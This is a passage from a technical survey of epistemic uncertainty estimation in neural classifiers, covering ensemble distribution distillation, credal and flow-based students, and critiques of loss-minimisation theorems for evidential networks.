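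where E averages over the student's Dirichlet. The first term is a cross-entropy that weights each class by its average probability, so a class with probability 0.0000001 hardly matters. The second term stops the Dirichlet from becoming infinitely sharp. In the thousand-class example, with a target concentration of 100,000 and without the added 1s, reverse KL gives the likely class about 1,600 times the gradient of each unlikely class. Forward KL gives it a fourteenth. Malinin and Gales had already used reverse KL for Prior Networks, but to deal with conflicting labels.

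Adding 1 to the parameters makes training more stable, because the digamma function and its derivative change very steeply below 1, but it also makes the target's spread less accurate. For ensemble B, whose three members each favour a different class, the target is Dir(1.65, 1.65, 1.65). Its mutual information is 0.176, compared with 0.460 for the ensemble and 0.311 for the maximum-likelihood fit. Leaving out the added 1s when computing the uncertainty would give 0.363.

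### Results on ImageNet and translation

On ImageNet, Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten networks into one. The student classified 77.1% of test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for a single network, 77.0% for a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction, and 79.0% for the ensemble. They tested unfamiliar inputs with ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside the thousand categories, and with three collections that show known categories in unusual forms, namely ImageNet-A (hard photographs), ImageNet-C (corrupted images) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions).

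| Images | Ensemble | Proxy targets | Averaging student | Distribution student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 0.546 / 0.627 | 0.546 / 0.629 | 0.484 | 0.520 / 0.532 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.888 / 0.867 | 0.888 / 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.868 / 0.846 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.820 / 0.775 | 0.820 / 0.773 | 0.808 | 0.801 / 0.769 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.861 / 0.841 | 0.861 / 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.837 / 0.814 |

*AUROC: total / epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is R. The proxy targets come directly from the ensemble's predictions for each test image.*

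The proxy targets detect unfamiliar images as well as the ensemble does, so the Dirichlet's limited shape does almost no harm to the ranking of images. The student loses accuracy at the next step, when it has to predict those Dirichlets for images unlike its training data, so a more flexible distribution would not fix the problem by itself. On ImageNet-O, the only collection with new categories, the student's epistemic uncertainty scores 0.532, barely above chance.

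Epistemic uncertainty was much more useful in translation from English to German. The ensemble again had ten members, and each output token (a word or part of one) was one of 40,000 classes.

| Input | Ensemble | Distribution student |
|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled tokens | 0.837 / 0.974 | 0.783 / 0.971 |
| Transcribed speech | 0.678 / 0.737 | 0.770 / 0.785 |
| German | 0.395 / 0.824 | 0.383 / 0.709 |
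| French | 0.250 / 0.736 | 0.159 / 0.601 |

*AUROC for detecting unfamiliar input: total / epistemic uncertainty.*

Total uncertainty does worse than chance on German and French, which means the models were usually more certain about foreign sentences than about English ones. One possible reason is that translation models often copy text they cannot translate, and copied text is easy to predict. The student's epistemic uncertainty still detects these inputs, though less well than the ensemble's.

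### An early use in dialogue

*Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy* (van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) applied the proxy loss to a system that helps people find restaurants and hotels. A belief tracker estimates what the user wants, such as an area or a price range, and a separate policy chooses the system's next action. A single tracker took 78 milliseconds per turn, while an ensemble of ten took 768, too slow for conversation on a private device. Distribution distillation left accuracy almost unchanged at 51.2% but cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.1 to 7.1 percentage points.

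The policy received the uncertainty as an extra input. In a trial with human users and about 550 dialogues per system, adding the student's confidence and epistemic uncertainty raised the success rate from 66.3% to 71.6%. For an averaging student, adding total uncertainty raised it from 64.1% to 68.3%. The gain was largest for an ordinary tracker without distillation, where adding confidence scores alone raised the rate from 49.0% to 67.1%.

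The trial therefore supports giving the policy some measure of uncertainty, but it does not show how much the epistemic part contributes. With simulated users, the best system used the averaging student's total uncertainty and succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the distribution student with epistemic uncertainty. Van Niekerk and colleagues suspect that the simulator's requests contained little noise, which would make total uncertainty more informative there than with people.

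### A network as its own teacher

*Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) avoids training an ensemble. The network computes its features once per training image, then makes several noisy copies by multiplying the features by random numbers centred on 1. The final layer turns each copy into a probability vector, and these vectors are the teacher's predictions. The same layer applied to the noise-free features gives the student's Dirichlet.

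The student and teacher train together. Cross-entropy on the labels trains the noisy predictions, while a forward KL term pulls the student towards a Dirichlet fitted to those predictions. Raising the temperature widens that Dirichlet. Forward KL causes less trouble here because the student's and teacher's logits differ only by the noise, so their distributions overlap from the start. After training, the noise is no longer needed, and a prediction takes the same amount of computation as in an ordinary network.

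On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.7% and cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.0 points to 2.5. An ensemble of five reached 79.3%, with a gap of 1.4 points. Detection of unfamiliar images gives a less favourable picture of the epistemic part:

| Model | SVHN: total | SVHN: aleatoric | SVHN: epistemic | LSUN: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.818 | – | – | – |
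| Self-distilled network | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.800 |
| Ordinary ensemble of five | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Student of five self-distilled networks | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.864 |

*AUROC, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.*

On SVHN, epistemic uncertainty is the self-distilled network's worst score, slightly below the total uncertainty of a single ordinary network. This is unsurprising because the noisy predictions all come from one set of features. They measure how sensitive the final layer is to noise, whereas separately trained networks can learn different features that fit the training data equally well. The designer also chooses the amount of noise, and its effect need not shrink as the training set grows.

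For the last row of the table, Fathullah and Gales returned to a real ensemble. They trained five self-distilled networks and distilled them into one Dirichlet student, which raised the epistemic score from 0.812 to 0.876 on SVHN and from 0.800 to 0.864 on LSUN. They also tried a student that predicts a distribution over Dirichlets, to preserve differences among the five networks, but it scored lower than the Dirichlet student, with 0.745 on SVHN and 0.807 on LSUN.

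*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* uses another substitute for an ensemble, the varied predictions that a teacher language model gives under different prompts. The spread of these predictions likewise measures sensitivity to wording more directly than it measures gaps in what the model has learned.

### Distributions over logits

The deep latent factor model of Park, Lee and colleagues treats each ensemble member as a random draw from a distribution over functions. A student network maps an input x to an average logit vector μ(x) and a list of factors Φ(x). A sampled member then has logits

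μ(x) + L·Z·Φ(x)

where Z is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers and L is a learned matrix that links the classes. Training alternates between estimating the Z that best explains each teacher and updating the student.

One draw of Z gives a complete classifier that can be run on any number of images, so the model can represent how a member's errors on one image relate to its errors on another. A Dirichlet describes each image separately. L can also represent classes whose logits rise and fall together. But the covariance of the logits for a single image is L·Lᵀ times the squared length of Φ(x), so the pattern of disagreement between classes is the same for every image and only its size varies, much as α₀ alone controls a Dirichlet's spread around its mean. Prediction needs one pass through the student, followed by random draws that take little compute.

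*Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible student, which learns to turn random noise into logits that could have come from the ensemble. Each training step draws a noise vector z₀ and one teacher's logits z₁, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains a small network to predict the direction z₁ − z₀, given that point and the image's features. To make a prediction, the student starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions. With enough capacity, it can represent a distribution of logits of any shape, including several clusters or a crescent.

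The method needs one pass through a large network to compute the features, plus about five evaluations of a small network per sample. On CIFAR-100, the large network took 1.4 milliseconds per image, and the small one took 0.1 milliseconds for a batch of 256 samples. Simulating 256 ensemble members therefore takes roughly 1.9 milliseconds per image. However, the method has to estimate uncertainty from these samples rather than calculate it with a formula.

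The two teams disagree about which student is best:

| Study | Student | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Dirichlet, proxy loss | 67.6 | 1.24 | 7.4 |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Flow | 64.2 | 1.67 | 11.4 |
| Park, Lee and colleagues | Latent factor | 79.7 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| Park, Nam and colleagues | Dirichlet, proxy loss | 76.1 | 1.03 | 8.4 |
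| Park, Nam and colleagues | Flow | 76.1 | 0.93 | 5.6 |

*CIFAR-100. Accuracy in per cent; the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points. Log loss is the average cross-entropy on the true labels, so lower is better.*

Each team's own method has the best log loss in its study, and the flow student's accuracy differs by twelve points between the studies. They used different ensembles and networks, so the accuracies are not directly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that the training setup matters at least as much as the type of student. The latent factor student is far more accurate than its rivals, but the Dirichlet student has the smaller calibration gap. All these metrics measure the quality of the averaged prediction, not of the epistemic uncertainty estimate.

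The flow student also detected SVHN images better than the Dirichlet student when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.934 against 0.895. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.935. The detection score was entropy, so this result is also about total uncertainty.

An experiment on the choice of distillation images provides better evidence that shape matters. Park, Nam and colleagues distilled the same ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 training images, on two increasingly altered versions, and on images from another dataset. The variance of the members' predictions rose from 0.0018 to 0.1436 across the four. The flow student's log loss improved each time. The Dirichlet student did best with mildly altered images and then got worse, as expected if it could not represent the additional disagreement.

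### Intervals instead of distributions

A credal set is a convex set of probability vectors that a learner considers possible, with no claim about which are more likely. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) builds one from an ensemble by recording the lowest and highest probability any member gives each class. The student learns these intervals. For K classes, it outputs 2K + 1 numbers: a single probability vector for prediction, the width of each interval, and a weight that sets where the vector lies within the intervals.

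The highest entropy of any vector in the set measures total uncertainty, the lowest measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them measures epistemic uncertainty. Finding the two extremes takes a small optimisation after the single forward pass.

In the earlier ten-class example, the two disputed classes get intervals from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the other eight get intervals of zero width. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.193, the same as the ensemble's, whereas the maximum-likelihood Dirichlet gave 0.262. However, intervals ignore how many members make each prediction. If nine members predict (0.5, 0.5) and one predicts (0.9, 0.1), the mutual information is 0.034, but the credal measure is 0.368. Adding members can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so the amount of uncertainty also depends on the size of the ensemble.

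With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the credal student's epistemic uncertainty detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.909 for the Dirichlet student and 0.900 for the five-member ensemble. The credal student outperformed the ensemble it learned from, so closer imitation cannot fully explain its advantage. Part of the gain may come from using a different uncertainty measure, since the ensemble's score used mutual information. With ResNet-18, the credal student's advantage over the Dirichlet student was smaller (0.887 against 0.878) and well within the variation between runs. On VGG-16, the credal student was also worse calibrated, with a calibration gap of 6.7 points against 3.8.

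This method does not yet solve the problem of many classes either. Wang and colleagues expect trouble with a hundred or more classes, because most probabilities are then close to zero, which could destabilise the part of the loss that learns the interval widths.

Credal prediction does not require distillation. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) argues that retraining a large model even once is rarely feasible, which rules out most ensembles. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, instead count the training examples near an input in a trained network's feature space, and the credal set narrows as the count rises. Hofman and colleagues compared methods based on second-order distributions and credal sets for selective prediction on ImageNet, and some methods of each kind beat a single network. They concluded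 that the choice between the two matters less for this task than how the underlying ensemble is built.

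## Whether class labels can teach a network to report its own ignorance

A distilled student copies its spread from an ensemble, whereas evidential networks and Posterior Networks learn their second-order distributions by minimising a loss on class labels, much as an ordinary classifier learns its probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that this cannot work in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), and published a more general version of the argument in 2023. Their central claim is correct and can be proved in a few lines, but two of their theorems are wrong as stated, and their simulation supports a different conclusion from the one they draw.

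### Why labels can teach probabilities

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster has to state a probability q of heads. With the squared error summed over both classes, the loss is 2(1 − q)² after heads and 2q² after tails. The expected loss is

0.7 × 2(1 − q)² + 0.3 × 2q² = 0.42 + 2(q − 0.7)²

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Not every loss behaves this way. The absolute error, 1 − q after heads and q after tails, has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.4q, so the best forecast is q = 1, although the forecaster knows that the coin often lands tails.

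A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls the rule strictly proper if this minimum is unique. Squared error and cross-entropy are strictly proper, while absolute error is not proper. Ordinary classifiers can learn probabilities from labels because they are trained with strictly proper losses. If the true probability of a class is 0.7, no training label equals 0.7, but the average loss over many labels approximates the expected loss, which is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.7.

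### The argument in four steps

Bengs and colleagues ask whether the same approach can work one level up. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each input has one true vector of class probabilities, θ, and its labels are random draws from θ. Labels therefore carry information about θ.
2. A second-order distribution Q describes what a learner believes about θ. Since θ is constant, nature never draws values of θ from Q, and there is no sample from which to estimate Q.
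3. A training loss for Q therefore has to compare Q with a label, skipping the level of probabilities in between.
4. Minimising such a loss gives the learner no reason to report a Q that matches what it actually knows.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth does not automatically follow from them and needs a proof. A network can learn probabilities from labels, even though a label is not a probability. Bayesian inference also turns labels into a distribution over θ, as it did for the pocket coin.

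### Ten tosses or ten thousand

Bengs and colleagues start with a single coin, so there are no inputs to consider. The evidential loss of Sensoy and colleagues, without its penalty, is the squared error averaged over Q. The Posterior Network averages cross-entropy over Q instead. Both errors are convex functions of the forecast, so by Jensen's inequality the error of the mean forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. Moving all of Q's mass to its mean therefore never raises the loss.

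The table compares three reports after 7 heads in 10 tosses and after 7,000 heads in 10,000. The Bayesian report starts from a flat distribution and adds the counts.

| Report | 7 heads in 10 | 7,000 heads in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass at 0.7 | 0.4200 | 0.4200 |
| Bayesian: Dir(8, 4) or Dir(7001, 3001) | 0.4564 | 0.4200 |
| Flat: Dir(1, 1) | 0.6667 | 0.6667 |

*Average squared error per toss. In the second column, the Bayesian report's loss exceeds the point mass's by 0.00004.*

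The point mass scores better in both cases. It is nearly right after 10,000 tosses, but after ten it implies complete certainty about the coin's bias, which still has a standard deviation of 0.13 in the Bayesian report.

For any Q, ten tosses with seven heads give the same average loss as 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads. This is true of every loss that scores labels one at a time and then averages, with or without a penalty on each label. The best report can therefore depend on the share of heads, but not on the number of tosses.

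The variance term in the evidential loss is the measure of epistemic uncertainty that corresponds to squared error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* shows that the corresponding measure for any strictly proper loss is zero only at a point mass. Without the penalty, training therefore lowers both the network's error and the epistemic uncertainty it reports.

Bengs and colleagues point out that the same mistake is possible one level down. Suppose a forecaster guesses by drawing at random from its own forecast, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is then the absolute error from the first example, and the forecast that minimizes it is again falsely certain.

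### Two requirements and three theorems

The 2022 paper sets out what a suitable loss would have to achieve. Let Q_N be the distribution that minimises the loss on N labels from the same coin. Bengs and colleagues require that

- the expected uncertainty of Q_N never rises as N grows, and falls at some point;
- Q_N converges to a point mass at the true θ as N goes to infinity.

These conditions require only that the learner become less uncertain as it sees more tosses and end up certain of the right answer. They do not specify how uncertain it should be after ten tosses.

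Theorem 1 covers losses that average a convex error over Q and add no penalty. These losses fail the first requirement because Q_N is a point mass at every N, so its uncertainty cannot decrease.

The other two theorems concern losses with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from Q to the flat distribution. Up to a constant, this is the same as subtracting λ times the differential entropy of Q. The Posterior Network uses this penalty. Bengs and colleagues treat the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues as essentially the same, but that penalty is computed after removing the true class's evidence, so the theorems do not strictly apply to it. According to Theorem 2, if λ is above a certain bound, Q_N stays spread out however large N gets, which violates the second requirement. According to Theorem 3, if λ is below another bound, Q_N is still always a point mass, which violates the first. Bengs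 and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a gap between the two bounds.

They also make an informal argument about the penalty. Suppose a learner knows a coin's bias exactly. If the coin is fair, replacing the flat distribution with a point mass at 0.5 lowers the expected squared error from 0.667 to 0.5. If the coin has two heads, a point mass at 1 lowers it from 0.667 to 0. The reduction is four times as large for the two-headed coin, so the same penalty may keep the learner's report flat for the fair coin but not for the two-headed one. The flat report would then reflect how little the learner gains by concentrating the distribution, rather than ignorance of the bias.

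### The entropy of a point mass

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of Theorems 2 and 3. Both proofs set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0, but the correct value is minus infinity. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is −4.6 for a width of 0.01 and falls without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. With two classes, the flat distribution has width 1 and entropy 0, the highest possible value, so the proofs give the most certain distribution the same entropy as the least certain one.

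With the correct value, the penalty on a point mass is infinite for any positive λ, so a point mass can never minimise the penalised loss, and Theorem 3 fails. The theorem also requires λ to be no larger than the smallest ratio of the Jensen gap to the entropy, which no positive λ can satisfy because differential entropy on the simplex is never positive. Using ordinary discrete entropy, which is 0 at a point mass, would not fix the theorem, because moving a tiny share of the mass away from a point raises the entropy much faster than it raises the gap, making the smallest ratio zero.

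The correction strengthens Theorem 2. Shen and colleagues show that the second requirement fails for every positive λ, because the width of the optimal distribution depends on λ and not on N. The overall conclusion therefore still holds for these losses, which fail the first requirement without a penalty and the second with any penalty on each label.

### A simulation that fits a different loss

Bengs and colleagues also computed the loss-minimising distributions for simulated coins, using squared error. They divided the range of possible biases into 1,000 bins and measured entropy in bits, so a point mass scores 0 and the flat distribution 9.97. These are some of the results for a fair coin:

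| λ | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.530 | 4.869 | 3.441 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 8.189 | 6.430 | 4.935 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.678 | 8.190 | 6.530 | 4.870 |

*Mean entropy in bits over ten runs.*

The values are nearly equal along the diagonals, where N/λ is the same. With λ = 1 and 100 tosses the entropy is 8.189, and with λ = 10 and 1,000 tosses it is 8.190. The loss in the paper cannot produce this pattern because it adds the penalty to every label. N would drop out, and the row for λ = 1 would stay close to 9.97 throughout.

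The numbers do fit a loss with a single penalty for the whole dataset. Its minimiser is approximately a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N), which gives entropies of 8.19, 6.53 and 4.87 bits when N/λ is 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The three-class results in the paper's appendix also fit. For λ = 10, the same calculation gives 6.95 bits at 1,000 labels and 3.62 at 10,000, and the paper reports 6.91 and 3.62. The exception is the smallest positive penalty, λ = 10⁻⁵, where the paper reports an entropy of exactly 0 after ten tosses and the formula gives about 1.5 bits.

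Bengs and colleagues take the table to support their theorems, because a large λ leaves the distribution far from a point mass even with huge samples. But the values in every row fall steadily as tosses accumulate, which meets their two requirements. The table therefore appears to show that a loss with one penalty per dataset behaves well.

For cross-entropy and λ = 1, that loss is ordinary Bayesian inference. Bengs and colleagues cite a result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker from 2016, according to which the Bayesian posterior minimises

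Σₙ E[−ln p(yₙ)] + D(Q‖prior)

where the sum runs over all N labels, E averages over Q, and the divergence from the prior appears once. With a flat prior, the minimiser after seven heads in ten tosses is Dir(8, 4), and after 7,000 in 10,000 it is Dir(7001, 3001), whose standard deviation is only 0.005. The data term grows with N while the penalty stays fixed, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. Repeating the penalty for every label makes both terms grow together.

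Bengs and colleagues consider a version of this repair, in which λ shrinks as N grows, and object that someone outside the learner then controls its uncertainty. But that is equally true of any Bayesian method, since someone has to choose the prior.

### Why no loss on single labels can be strictly proper

The 2022 theorems cover only particular losses, so they left open whether another loss could work. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) addresses this general question by extending proper scoring rules to second-order distributions. A forecaster believes Q and reports Q̂, which may differ from Q, and a loss L(Q̂, y) scores the report against a single label y. The loss is proper if, for every Q, reporting Q̂ = Q minimizes the expected loss under Q, and strictly proper if it is the only report that does so.

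A short argument rules out strictly proper losses. If the true probabilities were θ, the expected loss of a report would be Σ θₖ L(Q̂, k). The forecaster does not know θ and has to average over Q, which replaces each θₖ with its mean mₖ:

expected loss = Σ mₖ L(Q̂, k)

The belief affects this expression only through its mean. The belief about the laboratory's coin is a spike at 0.5 and the belief about the pocket coin is flat, but both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so each report has the same expected loss for both coins. Strict properness would require the spike to be the only best report for the laboratory's coin and the flat distribution to be the only best report for the pocket coin, which is impossible. This holds whatever the shape of the loss, its penalty or the family of distributions.

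Some losses are proper but not strictly proper, such as the cross-entropy of the mean, −ln m_y, where m is now the mean of the report. This loss gives the same value to every report with the same mean, so a truthful report minimizes the expected loss, but so does any other report with that mean. The spread then depends on other parts of the method, such as the 1 that evidential networks add to each class's evidence.

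The main theorem of the 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that certain losses can never be proper. It covers two cases: penalised losses that favour flat distributions, and nearly continuous losses that rank reports by the mean probability they give to the observed class. With two classes, the squared error of the mean, 2(1 − m_y)², fits the second case, yet it is proper because its expected value is lowest whenever the report has the same mean as the belief, as a truthful report does.

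The proof fails because it assumes that some belief always satisfies a certain inequality. For the squared error of the mean, the inequality becomes m < m/2, where m is the mean probability of one class, and no positive m satisfies it. The published version and the earlier preprint both have this problem. "Strictly proper" would have been correct, and Bengs and colleagues use that term in their conclusion. They also say there that their results do not completely rule out a suitable loss, but the short argument does rule one out for strictly proper losses on single labels.

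Shen and colleagues consider the 2023 result of limited relevance, because evidential methods in practice minimise a KL divergence to a target distribution. This is a good defence of distillation, whose target comes from an ensemble. But the short argument still applies to methods that train on labels, because their target for each example depends on that example's label, so the divergence is still a function of a report and a label.

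### Adding a prior or a teacher

A prior solves the problem for a coin because every toss concerns the same θ, so we can count the tosses. But most photographs appear only once in a training set. What a learner knows about a new photograph depends on how far the labels of other photographs constrain the answer, and a loss that scores each photograph separately has no term for this. The Bayesian solution is to put a prior over all the network's weights, but computing the posterior is infeasible for a large network, so researchers use ensembles and other approximations. Carlotti and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the evidence from an estimated density instead of learning it from a loss.

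An ensemble supplies the probabilities that class labels lack. Distribution distillation trains a student on the members' probability vectors, which come from networks drawn from the distribution that the training procedure might have produced. The student's second-order forecast is therefore scored against a probability instead of an outcome. Bengs and colleagues note that Murphy and von Holstein studied scores of this kind in 1971. The student's loss is a negative log density, which is strictly proper for the same reason that cross-entropy is for labels.

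Shen and colleagues tested this remedy by training networks on different random subsets of the data and distilling them into one student. They compared the student with eight existing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four collections of unfamiliar images for each dataset. The new student and the original ensemble distillation were generally best at detecting the unfamiliar images, most clearly on CIFAR-100. The new student's epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew.

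If a distilled student learns poorly because it is too small or saw too few images during distillation, its targets contain no information about that failure.

### Asking for a second label

Labels can do more if each input has several of them. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose it assigns a probability of 50% to every scan in a large group. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model has not learned to tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, both cases produce equal numbers of "cast" and "no cast" labels.

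The difference shows up when a second doctor labels the same scans independently. The two doctors disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and always agree on clear ones. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Scans in the group | Both say cast | They disagree | Neither says cast | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
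| Evenly spread | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.083 |
| All clear | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

*θ is the true probability of "cast" for a scan. Its variance equals the share of scans on which both doctors say "cast", minus the square of the overall share of "cast" labels.*

The short argument doesn't apply to pairs of labels, because the expected loss on a pair depends on averages of products θⱼθₖ, and therefore on the covariance of the belief as well as its mean. The loss has to score the pair jointly, since adding two separate losses would bring back the original problem. For a Dirichlet, two labels are enough to determine the whole distribution. Both labels are class k with probability mₖ(αₖ + 1)/(α₀ + 1), so once the mean is known, the rate of agreement determines α₀. Two tosses of the pocket coin agree with probability 2/3, and two tosses of the laboratory's coin with probability 1/2. Cross-entropy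 on pairs is therefore strictly proper among Dirichlets.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their network predicts both labels of a pair at once, and training minimises the ordinary cross-entropy of the pair. They compare the network to a student who may look at someone else's answer before giving their own. A student who already knows the material gains nothing by looking. The network's uncertainty about class y is

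V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

where p(y) is its probability for y before seeing any label, and p(y | y) is its probability for y after seeing that the other label was y. In the group of clear scans, one "cast" label raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 1, so V = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the ambiguous group the probability stays at 0.5 and V is zero. These values match the variances in the table.

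Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs occur as often as it predicts, then V(y) equals the average squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of y. If V(y) is 0.0025, for example, the predicted probability is typically off by about 0.05. The proof makes no assumption about how the true probabilities depend on the input, and it does not require the network to fit the data well.

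They illustrate the last point with an artificial two-class problem in which the true probability varies quickly in some places and slowly in others. With a large training set, an ensemble's uncertainty was low in a region where it fitted the probabilities badly, because all its members made the same error. An evidential network's uncertainty was high in a region where it fitted them well. The uncertainty estimated from pairs matched the actual error. Johnson and colleagues also report that on CIFAR-10H, which has several people's labels for each photograph, their estimates were well calibrated and better than those of the existing methods they tried. In synthetic language and navigation tasks, the method let them reliably detect false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained no examples of either.

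Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k labels per input. They call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs for which it predicts a given second-order distribution, the true class probabilities follow that distribution. The model's expected entropy then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. This answers Wimmer and colleagues' objection that an ignorant learner's expected entropy could be far from the true value, although the estimate may still be wrong for a single input.

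With k labels per input, we can estimate the first k moments of the distribution, and the gap from full calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough to measure uncertainty by squared error, which depends only on means and variances, but Shannon entropy generally requires more. One of the proposed methods adjusts an existing classifier after training, and the number of examples it needs grows as the number of classes to the power k. For ten classes, that factor is 100 with two labels and 100,000 with five.

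Repeated labels are sometimes easy to get. Several people can annotate the same photograph, and a large teacher model can supply as many labels as its student needs. In other cases, as Ahdritz and colleagues concede, repeated labels are impossible to get. A patient's illness, for example, has only one outcome.

Pairs also measure a particular kind of ignorance, the failure to distinguish inputs whose true probabilities differ. For a single coin, pairs add no information beyond the separate tosses, because every toss has the same θ, so a learner with ten tosses still needs a prior. The guarantees also depend on calibration, which is averaged over inputs like those in the training data. A network can therefore predict pairs of labels perfectly for ordinary X-rays and still give a V of zero for a photograph of a cat.

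## The fixed target that evidential training fits

No loss on single class labels can make a truthful second-order distribution the only optimal output, yet a network trained on such a loss still outputs a Dirichlet for every input. Shen and colleagues derive the Dirichlet that this training targets. For most of the losses in use, it depends on the input's true class probabilities and the regularisation weight λ, but not on the number of training examples.

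### One divergence behind several losses

Researchers arrived at these losses by different routes. Malinin and Gales chose a target Dirichlet for each label, and Charpentier and colleagues took the Posterior Network's loss from a general theory of updating beliefs. Joo, Chung and Seo based their 2020 method, Belief Matching, on variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior by minimising a KL divergence. For an output distribution Q and a label y, the Belief Matching loss is

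loss = E[−ln p_y] + λ D(Q‖flat)

where E averages over Q. Up to a constant, this is also the Posterior Network's loss.

Dividing the loss by λ does not change which Q is best, and it lets the two terms merge:

loss/λ = E[ln Q(p) − ln p_y^(1/λ)] + constant

Up to a constant factor, p_y^(1/λ) is the density of a Dirichlet with parameter 1 + 1/λ for class y and 1 for every other class. Call that Dirichlet T_y. Then

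loss/λ = D(Q‖T_y) + constant

This is the reverse-KL loss of a Prior Network with β = 1/λ, without the term for OOD images. For example, setting λ to 0.01 in evidential training is equivalent to setting β to 100 in a Prior Network.

Now suppose that an input has true class probabilities θ₁, …, θ_K, so that label k occurs with frequency θₖ. As in a Prior Network, averaging the loss over the labels averages the parameters of the targets. The best output is therefore

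αₖ = 1 + θₖ/λ, so α₀ = K + 1/λ

With a prior other than the flat Dirichlet, its parameters replace the 1s.

The same steps work for the squared error if the penalty applies to all the evidence. The target is then a bell-shaped density centred on the true probabilities and cut off at the edges of the simplex. Its width again depends on λ. With two classes and λ = 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.05 when the true probabilities are far from the edges. This density is not a Dirichlet, so the network can only fit the closest Dirichlet to it.

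Shen and colleagues note that the result does not cover the Fisher-information variant of evidential deep learning. It also does not cover distillation, where the target comes from an ensemble.

### A worked example

If an input has the first of two labels 70% of the time, its true aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.611 nats.

| λ | Best output | Aleatoric (expected entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) |
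|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.7, 1.3) | 0.545 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | Dir(8, 4) | 0.597 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 31) | 0.609 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | Dir(7001, 3001) | 0.611 | 0.00005 |

*Uncertainties in nats.*

Dir(8, 4) is the Bayesian posterior from earlier for seven heads in ten tosses, and Dir(7001, 3001) is the one for 7,000 heads in 10,000. In effect, 1/λ is the number of tosses implied by the network's output for each input. With λ = 0.1, that number is ten, however large the training set.

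*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same quantity in Bayesian terms. In a "tempered" Bayesian update, each observed label counts τ times instead of once, and λ is 1/τ. This gives the loss a Bayesian derivation, but it doesn't make τ a measure of the amount of data. Charpentier and colleagues trained Posterior Networks with a weight of 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 100,000 observations per image, twice the number of images in the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

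Under the formula, the target shrinks to a point mass at the true probabilities as λ approaches zero. This is the false certainty that Bengs and colleagues found in losses without a penalty. As λ grows, the target approaches the flat Dirichlet, however much data there is.

### Larger training sets

The theorem describes the lowest possible expected loss, for a network that can give each input its own Dirichlet and is trained on unlimited data. A real network has seen most photographs once or not at all. Its uncertainty could still fall as the training set grows, without contradicting the theorem, simply because a small training set leaves it further from the optimum.

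Shen and colleagues therefore trained Belief Matching, a reverse-KL Prior Network, a Posterior Network and a Natural Posterior Network on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes. They measured accuracy and average mutual information on separate test images. Accuracy rose with the size of the training set, while mutual information stayed almost constant for all four methods. The same happened with artificial data made of three clusters of points in a plane. Shen and colleagues conclude that users cannot rely on mutual information to tell whether a network lacks knowledge.

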